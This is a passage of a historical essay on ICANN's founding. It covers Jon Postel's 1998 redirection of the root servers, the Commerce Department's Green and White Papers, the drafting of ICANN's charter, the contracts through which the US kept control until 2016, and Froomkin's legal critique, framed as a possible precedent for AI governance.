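# The founding of ICANN and the US delegation of internet names and numbers as a precedent for AI governance

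## Jon Postel, IANA and the root server redirection of January 1998

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is a private nonprofit corporation in California that coordinates the names and numerical addresses that computers use to find one another on the internet. The US government called for such a body in 1998, contracted it to do the work, and kept some legal control over it until 2016. Writers on AI governance now cite this history, some as a model and some as a warning, because a government handed control of a worldwide technology to a private organisation.

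Before 1998, most of the work of managing internet names and numbers fell to Jon Postel, an engineer at the University of Southern California, and Network Solutions, a Virginia company with a federal agreement. Nobody had settled who had final authority, or by what right. Postel forced the question in the last days of January 1998 by redirecting root servers.

### The root zone

Suppose a user types www.example.com into a browser. The network routes traffic by number, so the browser needs a numerical address, which it gets from the domain name system (DNS), a directory distributed over many computers. The user's machine sends the name to a name server, usually one run by the internet provider. If that server has no stored answer, it queries a root server. The root server holds a copy of the root zone, a short file listing every top-level domain (.com, .org, .uk) and the servers that answer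 for each, so it returns the addresses of the .com servers rather than the address of the website. The .com servers belong to the .com registry, which keeps the authoritative list of names ending in .com. The name server asks one of them for the addresses of the servers for example.com, then asks one of those for the numerical address of the website.

In 1998 the internet had thirteen root servers, lettered A to M. Root server A, at Network Solutions in Herndon, Virginia, held the master copy of the root zone, and the other twelve servers copied the zone from it.

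If two root servers published different lists, the same web address could take two users to different sites, or one of them to an error message, and e-mail would also go astray. The technology allows anyone to publish a rival root, and several people did in the 1990s, but hardly any users reached one. The law professor Froomkin (2000) explains in *Wrong Turn in Cyberspace* that nearly all name servers ran the same program, BIND, which came preset with the addresses of the thirteen root servers, and few administrators changed the setting. The root zone is authoritative, in Froomkin's phrase, "because the right people use it". *Competing DNS Roots*, a 2001 paper, argues that rivalry among roots is a healthy outlet when the dominant administrator is inefficient or abuses its power, but the engineers who ran the system considered splitting the root almost unthinkable.

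### Who held it, and by what right

As a graduate student at the University of California, Los Angeles, Postel proposed that a "czar (me?)" hand out the numbers that identify network services, and he took on the job. The Defense Department paid for his work there and later at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. In 1985 one of the department's agencies formally assigned the institute to manage the growth of the namespace. From about the end of 1988, Postel's group did this under the name Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, or IANA. Postel decided which top-level domains would exist and personally chose who would run the national ones.

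IANA had no legal existence apart from the institute. In 1994 Postel and his colleague Joyce Reynolds wrote that IANA had been chartered by a federal council and the Internet Society, an association of engineers and users. Froomkin points out that IANA was older than the Internet Society, which lacked the capacity to charter it, and that there is no record of the society trying to do so.

Postel's arrangements with the root server operators were even less formal. According to Huston's *The Governance of the Root of the DNS* (2025), he recruited them himself in the late 1980s, without contracts or payment. He seems to have looked for organisations that wanted the task, could do it well, and were in different parts of the world.

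Network Solutions, by contrast, had a written agreement with the National Science Foundation, the federal agency that funds academic research. The foundation engaged the company in 1993 to register names for the non-military internet and expected the work to cost about $1 million a year. The company ran the computer that held the root zone and entered changes to it but did not choose them, because the agreement incorporated an earlier technical memorandum that left policy to IANA. In September 1995 the foundation let the company charge $50 a year for each name, which turned a clerical task into a monopoly business just as companies began to want .com addresses.

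In November 1995, Postel endorsed creating a large number of new top-level domains, which would have meant more competition. His plan provided for 150 in the first year. Trademark owners objected because they were already fighting speculators who registered company names to sell them back, and they saw every new domain as another place where this could happen. The plan failed to gather enough support.

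The International Ad Hoc Committee tried again in 1996 and 1997 with a smaller proposal for seven new top-level domains, which many competing sellers would share. The engineer Dave Crocker, who took part, called the committee "a child of IANA" in *DNS root redirection test* (Crocker, 2009). Several organisations appointed its members, but Postel had the authority to act on its report. Crocker thinks the committee failed chiefly because it treated the matter as another engineering problem and never acted politically. In *Jon Postel's papers*, Gilmore (2025) recalls that the sellers formed a Council of Registrars (CORE), paid tens of thousands of dollars each to join, and had a registry built in San Francisco, with operators on duty around the clock and trial transactions going through. CORE still needed only to have the seven domains added to the root zone.

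A lawsuit had meanwhile shown that neither Network Solutions nor IANA would claim the authority to add top-level domains. In March 1997 a New York firm, PGP Media, asked Network Solutions to add about 530 of them. Network Solutions answered that it could not do so without IANA's direction, and when PGP Media sued, it wrote to Postel for confirmation. In its reply of 4 April, IANA denied having any authority over Network Solutions' operations or any power to create new domains without a consensus of the internet community. Network Solutions then asked the National Science Foundation, which in June told it to add nothing. Froomkin reads the exchange as the moment when the government demonstrated control of the root. The correspondence supports his reading, because a federal agency exercised a power that Postel had disclaimed.

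He is less obviously right about the operators, because no federal agency had tried to give most of them an order. In a newspaper column that June, *The domain name game*, Garfinkel (1997) wrote that Postel had "no legal authority" and ran the internet with the consent of the major players. He noted that the people who managed the root servers could therefore point them somewhere other than Network Solutions, and that it was not clear anyone would have legal recourse. Postel's own position had weakened by then. The Defense Department's research agency had cut off his funding on 1 April, and the European and Asian address registries had put together $75,000 so that he could continue.

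### The redirection

In July 1997 President Clinton directed the Commerce Department to privatise the DNS. Ira Magaziner, a White House adviser, led the group of agencies that worked out how. Carpenter (2025), who then chaired the Internet Architecture Board, recalls that in December Magaziner invited a series of engineers, including Postel, to his office. The group's proposal, the Green Paper, came out on 30 January 1998.

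Two days before that, at 5:04 p.m. California time, Postel sent the root server operators a digitally signed e-mail. Craig Simon, a doctoral researcher who had asked Postel for the text, later posted it to a mailing list on internet history (Simon 2002, *anyone remember when the root servers were hi-jacked?*). Postel wrote that the time had come "to take a small step" in the internet's management arrangements. He said IANA ought eventually to edit and publish the root zone directly. For now, he asked the operators to copy the root zone file from DNSROOT.IANA.ORG instead of from root server A. The file would be an exact copy of A's, and the procedures for changing it would stay the same.

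The redirection changed the order in which the root servers copied the root zone file. Until then, every other root server had copied it directly from server A. Now Postel's machine copied it from A, and the servers whose operators had complied copied it from Postel's machine. Users noticed nothing, because all thirteen servers still published the same list. But Postel could now change the list that the complying servers published. If he had added CORE's seven domains to his copy, those servers would have published them within a day or so while the rest would not, and the split that everyone feared would have begun.

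The operators switched to DNSROOT.IANA.ORG, a computer at Postel's institute that was separate from root server B, which the institute also ran. Simon wrote in a 1998 paper that they had switched to B, and Froomkin's article repeats this, but Simon withdrew the claim in a message that Touch (2002) forwarded to the history list. The address in the signed e-mail supports the correction. The correction is small but has some bearing on motive, because B was one of the thirteen root servers, whereas Postel had set up DNSROOT.IANA.ORG as a possible replacement for root server A.

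The number of servers that moved is harder to establish. Two news reports from February 1998 give five of the twelve, and the later one relays what Postel told Tech Monitor. An Internet Hall of Fame profile written after 2011 gives eight. Gilmore remembers "more than half", and Froomkin writes that most of the operators Postel asked complied. Some of the confusion comes from mixing up the operators Postel approached with those who complied. Froomkin says Postel wrote only to operators outside Network Solutions and the government. Gilmore says he worked down a list, starting with the operators most likely to agree, until one refused, which Gilmore thinks was the Army. The counts may also differ because some include root server B at Postel's own institute, which would make six if added to five outside operators. The figure of five is more credible because it dates from the same week and Postel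 had no evident reason to raise or lower it, but neither report names the five.

The signed e-mail making the formal request is dated 28 January. Postel told reporters that the exercise had begun on the 23rd, and the person who opened the 2002 discussion on the history list put it on the 27th. Simon believed that an unsigned version of the same text had gone out earlier. If so, the first operators may well have switched before the 28th, and the signed version perhaps followed because others had asked for proof that the instruction came from IANA.

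Gilmore writes that the operator who refused told Network Solutions, which told Magaziner. On about 30 January Magaziner called Postel, with lawyers for the university on the line. Gilmore, who does not say that he heard the call, summarizes it as "Put those back or you'll never work on the Internet again". Froomkin cites Magaziner's later statement that he had warned of criminal charges, and adds that it is unclear which statute would have applied.

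Magaziner was gentler in public. He told Tech Monitor that the timing was a bit dicey but that IANA had been perfectly within its rights. He said he admired and trusted Postel and did not think the redirection would happen again. *History of unannounced changes to the DNS core* (Donelan, 2003) preserves an Associated Press report in which a Network Solutions spokesman was less forgiving, complaining of uncertainty over "who can authorize changes" to the internet's infrastructure.

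At 10:30 p.m. Pacific time on 3 February, Postel told the operators that the "root zone transfer verification test" was complete and that they should again take the file from root server A. It was already 4 February in Virginia, and he gave the press that date for the end of the exercise.

### What Postel was trying to do

The word "test" appears in that second message and in Postel's statement to reporters, but not in the first message. Much of the later argument depends on this difference.

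Crocker holds that the redirection was a test from the start. He says Network Solutions' spokesmen had been talking directly and vigorously about declaring independence from IANA, and the company held the master file. In his view, anyone responsible for keeping a service running would prepare a way around such a supplier and test it. He spoke with Postel about a week before the redirection and again about a week after, and found him surprised that Magaziner was upset or thought he should have been consulted. Crocker concedes that he "wasn't privy to any of his planning".

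In a second message (2002), Simon argued that Postel meant to bring the root under IANA's control, "where he honestly thought it belonged". He considered the redirection neither a hijacking nor a technical test. His main evidence is the 28 January e-mail, which describes a step in a transition and does not mention testing or a return to the old arrangement. The operators Simon had interviewed told him that nobody had called it a test at the time. He also had a taped interview in which Magaziner said that Postel had proposed calling it a test during their telephone call, to save face.

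Magaziner is hardly a neutral witness to that call, but Simon's case does not depend on him, because the e-mail supports his account. So did Network Solutions, which said within days that it had heard no talk of a test until the story became public. Crocker's best reply is that Postel would never have announced a precaution against Network Solutions in a statement that the company was bound to read. That explains why the press statement did not mention a precaution, but it does less to explain why Postel did not tell the operators, whom he trusted and who would have had every reason to welcome a contingency plan. When Simon asked for any document showing that the danger had become urgent that particular week, Crocker offered none and instead cited the recollections of people who had talked with Postel.

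Postel's own explanation, in a Los Angeles Times interview that same February, *Net's Numbers Man Surveys the Domains*, lies between the two. He called the redirection an experiment to verify that IANA could run the primary root server, because he thought Network Solutions should no longer operate "this essential resource" once it became one competitor among many. He was describing a technical test for a transfer he already expected. His press statement is also open to both readings. It says the arrangements "may revert" after the test, which is odd wording if he had already decided to restore them.

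Gilmore gives a more specific motive. He says Postel feared that Network Solutions would refuse to load CORE's seven domains on root server A if he added them to the root zone, so he set out to bypass the company first. Gilmore was part of CORE, openly loathes Network Solutions, and was writing 27 years after the event, but his account has support. By 2002, Simon had concluded from his own interviews that Postel acted partly under pressure from CORE's members and that Gilmore was a leading voice for the redirection. Postel told the Los Angeles Times that it would be difficult to hold the CORE group together without a decision within a couple of months. The network engineer Woodcock (2025) vouched for the parts of the story he knew at first hand. Cerf (2025), one of the designers of the internet's basic protocols, had never heard this version but thought it made sense.

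Others who knew Postel give a milder account. Touch (2025), who worked at the same institute, says Postel told him the redirection was meant to show that the root was easy to move, so that no organisation could claim it just because moving it would be hard. Carpenter (2025) remembers it the same way and adds that Postel was not inclined to power plays.

Most of these motives are compatible. Postel could have worried about Network Solutions, wanted IANA to publish the root zone and had seven domains waiting, and he would have sent the same e-mail for any of the three reasons. The real disagreement is over whether he meant to hand the function back after a week, and on that point the documents support Simon. The request of 28 January gave no indication that the change was temporary.

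### Trust in place of law

The operators who complied did so "even with raised eyebrows", in Simon's words, though no contract obliged them to. They had dealt with Postel for a decade. The engineer John Klensin told the Internet Hall of Fame that Postel habitually took advice privately, insisted that the final decision was his, and expected to take the criticism if it went wrong. Postel himself brought up the government's complaint in his interview with the Los Angeles Times, saying that many officials wanted to know how IANA could do such a thing without asking them. He said IANA had never consulted them on anything until then, "so why would it occur to us to go and ask them this time?"

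He knew the limits of this authority. He told the same newspaper that the universities would do whatever IANA said and the government agencies might do whatever the government said, but that he did not know what would happen with the servers at Network Solutions. Postel could therefore redirect some of the root servers on trust, but not all of them, and a partial redirection was safe only while both copies of the root file stayed identical. He could show that Network Solutions was replaceable, but he could not have added even one domain to the root without splitting the internet, unless the government's operators followed him.

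The government paid for Network Solutions' agreement and had long paid for IANA, and a telephone call from the White House was enough to make Postel give way. Simon suspects that the threat also made Network Solutions more wary of acting unilaterally. But Magaziner could cite no statute, and the government had no contract with the universities and foreign institutions that had switched. He needed Postel to write to them to get their servers back to root server A, and they followed that instruction as readily as they had followed the first.

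## The Green Paper, the White Paper and the incorporation of ICANN

The Clinton administration began planning to replace Postel's arrangement seven months before he redirected the root servers, as a small part of its policy on internet commerce. On 1 July 1997 it issued *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which Reagle (1997) reprinted in *W3C Activities Related to the US "Framework for Global Electronic Commerce"*. Its main principle was that the private sector should lead. Where commerce needed rules, the administration preferred contracts to regulation. The framework said little about domain names, apart from trademark disputes. A working group under the Commerce Department would consider what contribution, "if any", government might make to a competitive system for registering them.

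Clinton's order to federal agencies on the same day went somewhat further. The Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents printed it as *Memorandum on Electronic Commerce* (1997). He told the Secretary of Commerce to support efforts to make the governance of the DNS "private and competitive", which left room for the department to back somebody else's plan. The department later wrote that the president had told it to "privatize" the system and to promote international participation in its management, but Clinton's instruction on domain names does not mention international participation.

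In a keynote published by the Internet Governance Project (2024), the internet governance scholar Milton Mueller credits the Framework with the architecture of what became ICANN. The credit is fair for the method, since ICANN would govern by private contract. But the Framework includes no plan for a corporation or board, and no timetable. The department worked those out over the following seven months, after reading more than 430 public comments.

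### The Green Paper

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency in charge of the work, released its plan on 30 January 1998, while some of the root servers were still copying from Postel's machine. On 20 February it published the plan in the Federal Register as a proposed rule, a draft regulation open to public comment. The plan, *Improvement of Technical Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998), was commonly known as the Green Paper.

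NTIA thought that four tasks needed a single coordinator: allocating blocks of addresses, overseeing the root servers, deciding when to add top-level domains, and keeping track of the technical parameters that internet protocols share. It proposed to give all four to a new private nonprofit corporation, based in the United States because the people who did the work were there. IANA's staff would move to the corporation and work under a chief executive with a business background. The corporation would take over operations by 30 September 1998, and the government would stop overseeing it by 30 September 2000. NTIA described these dates as a compromise between the worry that the government would leave the DNS to an untested body too early and the worry that it might never leave without a deadline.

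The board would have fifteen members. The regional address registries would choose three, the Internet Architecture Board two, the domain name registries and registrars two, and internet users seven, and the chief executive would hold the last seat. Government officials could not serve. The associations that were to choose the nine directors for users and the domain name business did not exist yet.

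NTIA wanted to open the rest of the system to competition, so it separated two businesses that Network Solutions combined, the registry and the registrar. Each top-level domain can have only one registry. A registrar sells names to the public and sends the details to the registry, so any number of registrars can sell names in the same domain. Hardly anyone objected to competing registrars.

Competing registries were more contentious. A business could not move to another registry without changing its internet address, which it might have printed on everything it owned, so a registry could attract customers with low prices and then raise them. NTIA conceded the danger but expected market pressure to discourage this. It proposed an experiment with up to five new registries, each running one new top-level domain. The first five applicants to meet a list of requirements, including round-the-clock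 guards and a fully staffed duplicate site, would be chosen. This was a poor offer for CORE, which had seven domains waiting. NTIA considered favouring companies that had already invested, but it worried that IANA would have to defend its choice of who qualified, and it left the question open.

Network Solutions would keep .com, .net and .org. In return it would separate its registry from its registrar business, serve rival registrars on equal terms, and hand over root server A when the government told it to. NTIA added that the government would ideally leave all plans for competition to the new corporation, and that it might have to do so if its own plan failed to win substantial consensus.

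### The objections

More than 650 comments arrived by the deadline of 23 March. The engineers were mostly content with the Green Paper. In *IAB comments on Green Paper* (1998), the Internet Architecture Board welcomed the idea of a non-governmental body with international participation and declined to take a position on the details of public policy. Almost all the commenters supported a private nonprofit corporation. A small number wanted the US government to keep the job, and another small number wanted to give it to the United Nations or the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications. Most commenters disputed how much the US government should decide before the corporation existed.

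The European Commission made this complaint most forcefully. Reuters, in *EC slams domain proposal* (1998), quoted a draft reply in which the Commission wrote that the plan seemed to "consolidate permanent U.S. jurisdiction over the Internet as a whole". According to CORDIS, in *Commission proposes reply to US government's Green Paper on Internet governance*, the Commission wanted international governance of address allocation, the root and new top-level domains, and protocol parameters. NTIA meant to give an American corporation these same functions.

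The European Union sent its final reply in March, signed by a British minister and a European commissioner. Chapman (1998) reported in European Voice that the EU objected to the one-month comment period and asked for full consultations before the United States put parts of the plan into effect. It also protested that the Americans had ignored CORE, which had 88 member registrars, 35 of them in the EU. The Commission was partly defending its own interest, because it had helped draw up the plan behind CORE.

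Its complaint about jurisdiction was stronger. NTIA had suggested that anyone registering a name could agree in advance to have trademark disputes heard where the registry, its database or root server A was located. Root server A was in Virginia, so a trademark owner could have taken a registrant from any country to court there. American trademark owners supported the idea, but trademark owners and registrants abroad objected strongly.

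Other commenters worried that Network Solutions would dominate any market in which it still ran .com. Many opposed for-profit registries because of the cost of switching. Most critics of the board wanted more seats for their own group.

### What changed in the White Paper

The Secretary of Commerce, William Daley, signed the final policy on 4 June 1998. The department released it the next day, and the Federal Register published it on 10 June as NTIA's *Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998), or the White Paper. NTIA left most of the disputed points to a corporation that had not yet been formed, which was the approach it had called ideal in January.

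| Matter | Green Paper | White Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Fifteen seats, divided among named groups | No fixed number; an interim board designs the elections |
| New top-level domains | Up to five during the transition | None until the corporation decides |
| For-profit registries | A limited experiment | The corporation decides, though NTIA still favours competition |
| Standards for registries and registrars | A detailed federal list | The corporation writes them |
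| Trademark disputes | Each registry runs its own procedure above a federal minimum | The World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, recommends a uniform approach |
| Network Solutions | Splits its business and gives up root server A on instruction | Promises equal access and accepts the corporation's policies; no duty to split or to give up root server A |
| Governments | No officials on the board | Restricted from the board, but free to advise without a vote |
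| End of US oversight | By 30 September 2000 | The same date, with a preference for finishing before 2000 |
| Legal form | Proposed rule | Statement of policy |

NTIA explained that it had changed the paper's legal form because it had removed the provisions that would have regulated anyone. The White Paper was therefore a general statement of policy, with no mandatory provisions and no force of law. That choice later mattered in arguments over whether the department had acted lawfully.

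The four principles in the White Paper had all appeared in the Green Paper in similar words. Stability, which NTIA now ranked first, meant that the change must not disrupt the internet or create competing roots. Competition meant using markets wherever they could work. On private, bottom-up coordination, NTIA argued that where a task needed a coordinator, a private body would be more flexible than a government and closer to the way the internet had developed. Representation meant that the corporation's structure should reflect the range of users by function and geography. Some commenters had asked for further principles on human rights and free speech. NTIA refused, saying that existing protections would continue and that it was not setting up a system of internet governance.

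In both papers, NTIA denied that it was proposing "a monolithic structure for Internet governance". This was accurate about the corporation's scope, which would not include taxes, content or most of what people do online. Within that scope, however, NTIA wanted control of the top-level domains and the root "vested in a single organization", and it rejected a request that names and numbers be managed separately. It also recommended that the corporation require everyone who registered a name to accept a binding procedure for cases of cybersquatting, the registration of other people's trademarks for profit. Such a procedure goes well beyond technical administration, because it decides whether a person may keep a name.

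The Europeans were largely satisfied. In June an official told European Voice (1998) that the Commission seemed "much more comfortable" with the new paper, and the newspaper described the change as a U-turn. The following month, in *Internet Governance* (1998), the European Commission called its assessment "generally favourable". Its remaining doubts concerned the legal effect of incorporating the body in the United States, as NTIA still planned to do. NTIA answered that the corporation had to be somewhere and that any other country would have drawn similar objections. It had also kept the location of root server A on the list of places where a court could decide who owned a name, but it now limited this jurisdiction to the name itself and added the registrar's home country to the list.

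### The contest to form the corporation

NTIA offered to sign an agreement with a corporation formed by the private sector. It said that the four principles would guide its decision, but it didn't specify who should call the organisers together, how they should show consensus, or what would happen if two groups applied. It was also ambiguous about IANA. It wrote that IANA "describes a function more than an entity" and so could not supply the legal foundation for the corporation, yet it expected the organisers to want Postel and his staff involved. The Commission, for one, was already writing about "the new IANA Corporation" in July.

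A group of internet associations responded to the invitation by organizing a series of open meetings called the International Forum on the White Paper. The announcement, *White Paper follow up* (1998), scheduled the first meeting for 1 and 2 July in Reston, Virginia, chaired by Tamar Frankel, a law professor at Boston University. ICANNWiki's *International Forum on the White Paper* lists further meetings in Geneva, Singapore and Buenos Aires and puts total attendance at almost a thousand.

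The participants tried to record points of agreement and left drafting a charter until later. At Geneva, according to the IFWP's *Report from Workshop A* (1998), they agreed that the board should set policy on addresses by accepting or vetoing proposals from specialist councils. They also gave the board power to set policies and procedures for the root and top-level domains, but did not mention limiting it to accepting or vetoing proposals.

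Meanwhile, Postel was preparing his own drafts. The law firm Jones Day recounts in *ICANN* that he had emailed about a dozen large firms for help early in 1998. The message reached Joe Sims, a partner at Jones Day, who met Postel in California and took on the work without charge. Over the summer, while the Forum was still collecting points of agreement, the two men published successive drafts of articles and bylaws for comment.

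The Forum planned to finish in September, with a smaller, invited group writing a compromise at Harvard's Berkman Center and a public meeting ratifying it on the 19th. Tech Monitor reported that the organisers were still drawing up the invitation list on the morning of Friday 4 September, but by the afternoon appeared to have decided to cancel the Berkman meeting. In *Berkman Center White Paper Meeting Cancelled* (1998), Nesson, Lessig and colleagues explained that IANA and Network Solutions, until then the two parties most at odds, were making progress in private talks. The IFWP Steering Committee then cancelled the ratification meeting as well.

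The practical case for letting the two talk was that a charter either of them rejected would have been hard to put into effect. But the cancellation left the Forum without its own text, and people who had attended its meetings had no further part in the drafting unless IANA chose to listen to them.

IANA and Network Solutions published a joint draft on 17 September, the fourth in Postel's series, which named the body the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers. That weekend, when the ratification meeting should have taken place, some Forum participants met in Boston and rewrote the draft. They complained in *The Boston Meeting On The IANA/NSI Draft 4 Articles And By-Laws* (1998) that the joint draft neither came from the Forum nor matched what it had agreed.

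The Boston group's main changes concerned who would control the board. They required the first directors to create a membership "without exception". The joint draft had let the supporting organisations, the specialist bodies that would develop policy, nominate directors, and the Boston group removed that power. It also asked for roll-call votes, public conflict-of-interest statements and limits on what the corporation could do with the assets it received from the government. The group believed that it had reconciled the draft with the Forum's conclusions, but this was never tested at a meeting of the Forum.

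Postel and Sims issued a fifth draft on 28 September, this time without Network Solutions, and sent the plan to the government a few days later. Tech Monitor (1998) reported that the articles of incorporation seemed identical to that draft. NTIA told the reporter it had received at least two other plans, including the one from Boston, but it then negotiated with the corporation Postel and Sims had designed.

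### The first board and Postel's death

The plan came with a board already chosen. Jeff LeVee, another Jones Day lawyer, recalls in *Present At The Creations*, an interview in the Corporate Counsel Business Journal, that Postel and Sims found the directors with help from Vint Cerf and others. Sims told a congressional committee that Postel had looked for highly qualified people who did not represent any stakeholder group, because he thought such a board was most likely to win general support.

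Postel's approach made some sense, because every faction would have fought over a seat given to a rival, and NTIA had written that it was probably impossible to allocate seats in a way that satisfied everyone. The directors were also supposed to be temporary. But the approach fit badly with the White Paper, which called for an interim board that represented the functional and geographic diversity of the internet community. Postel included directors from several countries but did nearly the opposite of what the paper asked on functional diversity, and he and his advisers chose the board in private. Critics also doubted that the board was neutral. Michael Roberts, who became interim president, had been a founding director of the Internet Society, whose trustees had endorsed Postel's plan for new top-level domains in 1996.

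Postel was in hospital on the day his lawyers incorporated ICANN, so LeVee signed the first articles in his place. Postel died on 16 October 1998, before the government had accepted the plan. NTIA had expected his staff to provide continuity during the transition, but ICANN had to earn the root server operators' trust without him, and most internet users had never heard of its directors.

The board met in New York on 25 October. ICANN (1998) announced the next day that it had chosen Esther Dyson, a technology writer and investor, as interim chairman, and Roberts as interim president and chief executive. LeVee remembers the first meeting being in November, but the announcement is better evidence. ICANN had no income, and Jones Day continued to work without charge.

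According to NTIA (1998), the agency wrote about the proposal on 20 October, Dyson replied with revised bylaws on 6 November, and the agency was still reviewing them on 10 November. The revised charter, *Articles of Incorporation of Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (1998), is dated 21 November. It describes ICANN as a nonprofit public benefit corporation under California law, which has no shareholders, organised for "charitable and public purposes" and not for anyone's private gain. *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (1998), effective the same day, placed ICANN's main office in Los Angeles County.

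### "Privatization" and "multistakeholder"

People now often describe ICANN as the leading example of multistakeholder governance, in which companies, engineers, civil society and governments share decisions and governments hold no special authority. Mueller points out in his keynote that nobody used the word "multistakeholder" while ICANN was being founded, but "privatization" was common. The two policy papers fit his account, since NTIA wrote often about "stakeholders" but described the policy as privatisation.

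Mueller says the internet community adopted the newer word between 2002 and 2005, during the World Summit on the Information Society, a United Nations meeting where many governments challenged ICANN's legitimacy. The term came from earlier UN summits that had included civil society, and ICANN's defenders found that it appealed to the diplomats and campaigners they now had to persuade. Mueller dislikes the term, arguing that it conceals the question of who decides and that the real novelty of ICANN was the transfer of authority from states to private bodies. He advocates such transfers, so he has a reason to want the plainer description.

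NTIA had already proposed a board divided among interest groups in the Green Paper, so the practice was not entirely new in 2002. The later label fits the founding documents worst on the role of governments. In the White Paper, NTIA wrote that neither national governments acting as sovereigns nor intergovernmental organisations should take part in managing names and addresses. They could advise the corporation or participate as internet users, but they could not vote.

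## How the Commerce Department delegated authority and kept control until 2016

NTIA had barred governments from voting in ICANN, but the US government held a stronger power for the next eighteen years. ICANN could decide which top-level domains should exist, but its decisions took effect in the root only after the Commerce Department approved the changes in writing. The department created this arrangement through contracts with ICANN and Network Solutions, without legislation from Congress.

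### The contracts

The department and ICANN signed a memorandum of understanding on 25 November 1998, agreeing to design, develop and test ways for a private body to take over management of the DNS. The project was formally a study, which Froomkin explains ICANN was to carry out by acting as if privatisation had already happened. The department could end the arrangement on 120 days' notice, and it would otherwise lapse on 30 September 2000, the White Paper's deadline. For legal authority, the department relied mainly on a statute that lets it run joint projects with nonprofit organisations if they share the costs fairly.

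A separate contract covered IANA, which the University of Southern California was still running for the government. The university agreed to transfer the work, along with some staff and equipment, to ICANN around the end of 1998, before the department had consented. In February 2000 the department formalized the arrangement with a purchase order for IANA's services at a price of zero dollars. ICANN could charge others for the work, but only enough to cover its costs, and the department could review the fees.

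The agreement with Network Solutions was older and mattered more, because the company's computer held the master root zone. In October 1998, before ICANN had any contract, Network Solutions promised not to change the root without the department's written authorisation. It also promised to recognise whichever new corporation the government chose, but then put off doing so for a year. The Department of Commerce (1999) described the dispute in a letter to the chairman of a House committee. Network Solutions believed that it would be free to run .com, .net and .org without government supervision when its agreement expired. The department believed that it could put the work out to competition, and that the company would have no right to continue unless it won.

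ICANN and Network Solutions settled in November 1999. Network Solutions recognised ICANN, paid it $1 million immediately and promised up to $2 million a year. It also agreed to accept registrations only from ICANN-accredited registrars and not to set up a rival root. In return, it kept the .com registry for at least four more years, at a wholesale price of $6 a year for each name. ICANN promised the Commerce Department that it would not amend its registry agreement with Network Solutions without the department's approval, and that it would hand over its contracts with registries and registrars if the department withdrew its recognition. VeriSign bought Network Solutions in 2000 and took over its agreements.

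The Commerce Department could take back all the authority it had delegated if ICANN displeased it, so it seldom needed to give a formal order. In a 1999 letter, the department said ICANN should drop a planned fee of $1 a year on each domain name, open its board meetings to the public and complete the process for electing directors by June 2000. ICANN dropped the fee within two weeks, although its president had described the organization as "broke".

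The deadline of September 2000 passed without a handover. The department extended the memorandum several times and replaced it with looser agreements in 2006 and 2009, but it kept its authority over VeriSign's changes to the root and the IANA contract, which it could still use as leverage. In March 2012 NTIA rejected ICANN's bid to keep running IANA, saying that no bidder had met its requirements, which included stricter conflict-of-interest rules. ICANN bid again and won the contract that July.

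### How .info entered the root

In 2000 ICANN invited companies to propose new top-level domains and charged a non-refundable fee of $50,000 per application. That November it chose seven, including .info, which was proposed by a consortium of registrars called Afilias.

Afilias first had to sign a contract with ICANN setting the terms for running the registry. ICANN's IANA staff then prepared the new entry for the root zone, a few lines giving the name .info and the addresses of its name servers, and sent the request to the Commerce Department. Once the department had authorised the change in writing, VeriSign added the lines to the master file, and the other root servers copied them. The domain went into the root in June 2001.

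The department could block an addition to the root by refusing to authorise it, because VeriSign had promised to add nothing without the department's approval. It did not need to find another use for ICANN's contract or persuade ICANN's board to change its mind. The root server operators had made no such promise, but ignoring the new root zone file would have split the root.

The department had more influence before a request reached it than after. In 2005 ICANN was close to approving .xxx, a domain for pornography, when the head of NTIA wrote to ask for more time, citing thousands of letters from opponents. ICANN's board rejected the domain in 2007. It approved .xxx in 2011, after an independent panel had found against ICANN, and the department let the domain into the root despite its reservations. Officials described their part in root changes as procedural, which was fair for most requests.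 But ICANN might not send a request it expected the department to refuse, so the small number of formal refusals is poor evidence of how much the department influenced ICANN.

### Froomkin's case against the arrangement

Froomkin argued in 2000 that the arrangement was illegal because ICANN was making public policy with power delegated by a federal agency. He accepted that the government may leave technical standards to private bodies, and he thought much of ICANN's work, such as assigning protocol numbers, fell into this category. He also thought the department had probably played a small enough part in ICANN's founding to comply with the law that restricts agencies from creating corporations.

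His main example was the Uniform Dispute Resolution Policy, which ICANN adopted in 1999 to deal with cybersquatting. Anyone registering a name in .com, .net or .org had to agree to arbitration if a trademark owner anywhere in the world challenged the name. ICANN imposed this through the chain of contracts, requiring registrars to put the clause in every customer's contract and requiring Network Solutions to refuse names from any registrar that did not.

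The procedure often cost the trademark owner less than $1,000 and took at most about 45 days. Froomkin, who was affiliated with one of the companies providing arbitrators, thought it was unfair. The trademark owner chose the company from ICANN's list, so the companies had a reason to favour trademark owners. The registrant had to respond within twenty days of the notice being sent, and could lose the name while on holiday without ever seeing the complaint. A registrant who lost had ten days to go to court to stop the transfer, while a trademark owner who lost could sue at any time within the ordinary limitation period.

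To impose these rules itself, the Commerce Department would have had to follow the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules. The Act would have required it to publish a draft, invite comments and give reasons for its final decision, and a court could have overturned the result as arbitrary. ICANN did invite comments, but a small committee then met in secret to advise its staff on changes, and nobody could ask a court to review the policy as they could an agency's rule.

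Froomkin made two legal claims, and which one applied depended on how much control the department had kept. His statutory claim was that if the department could approve or overrule ICANN's decisions, they were in effect the department's own, and it had broken the Act by making rules without the required procedure. The department never formally approved the arbitration policy, but he argued that this made no difference, because the Act counts an agency's "failure to act" as action a court can review.

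Froomkin's constitutional claim covered the opposite case, in which the department had given up the right to overrule ICANN and so had handed public power to a private group. The Supreme Court had struck down such a transfer in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), where a law had let the larger coal producers and a majority of miners set wages and hours for everyone else in their district. The Court objected to letting private parties regulate people whose interests might be opposed to theirs. Froomkin thought ICANN's position was worse in one respect, since Congress had at least voted for the coal law. He made the claims as alternatives because ICANN and the department did much of their business in private, so outsiders could not tell how closely the department directed ICANN.

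Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, had reviewed the relationship that July. According to Froomkin, they concluded that the department had authority to sign its agreements with ICANN, and that the Act did not apply to ICANN's establishment because the department had neither set it up nor played a material part in choosing its board. He could accept most of this, since the auditors had examined whether the department could make the contracts and his complaint was about what it did with them afterwards. They had also not addressed the constitutional question.

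### The reply from ICANN's lawyers

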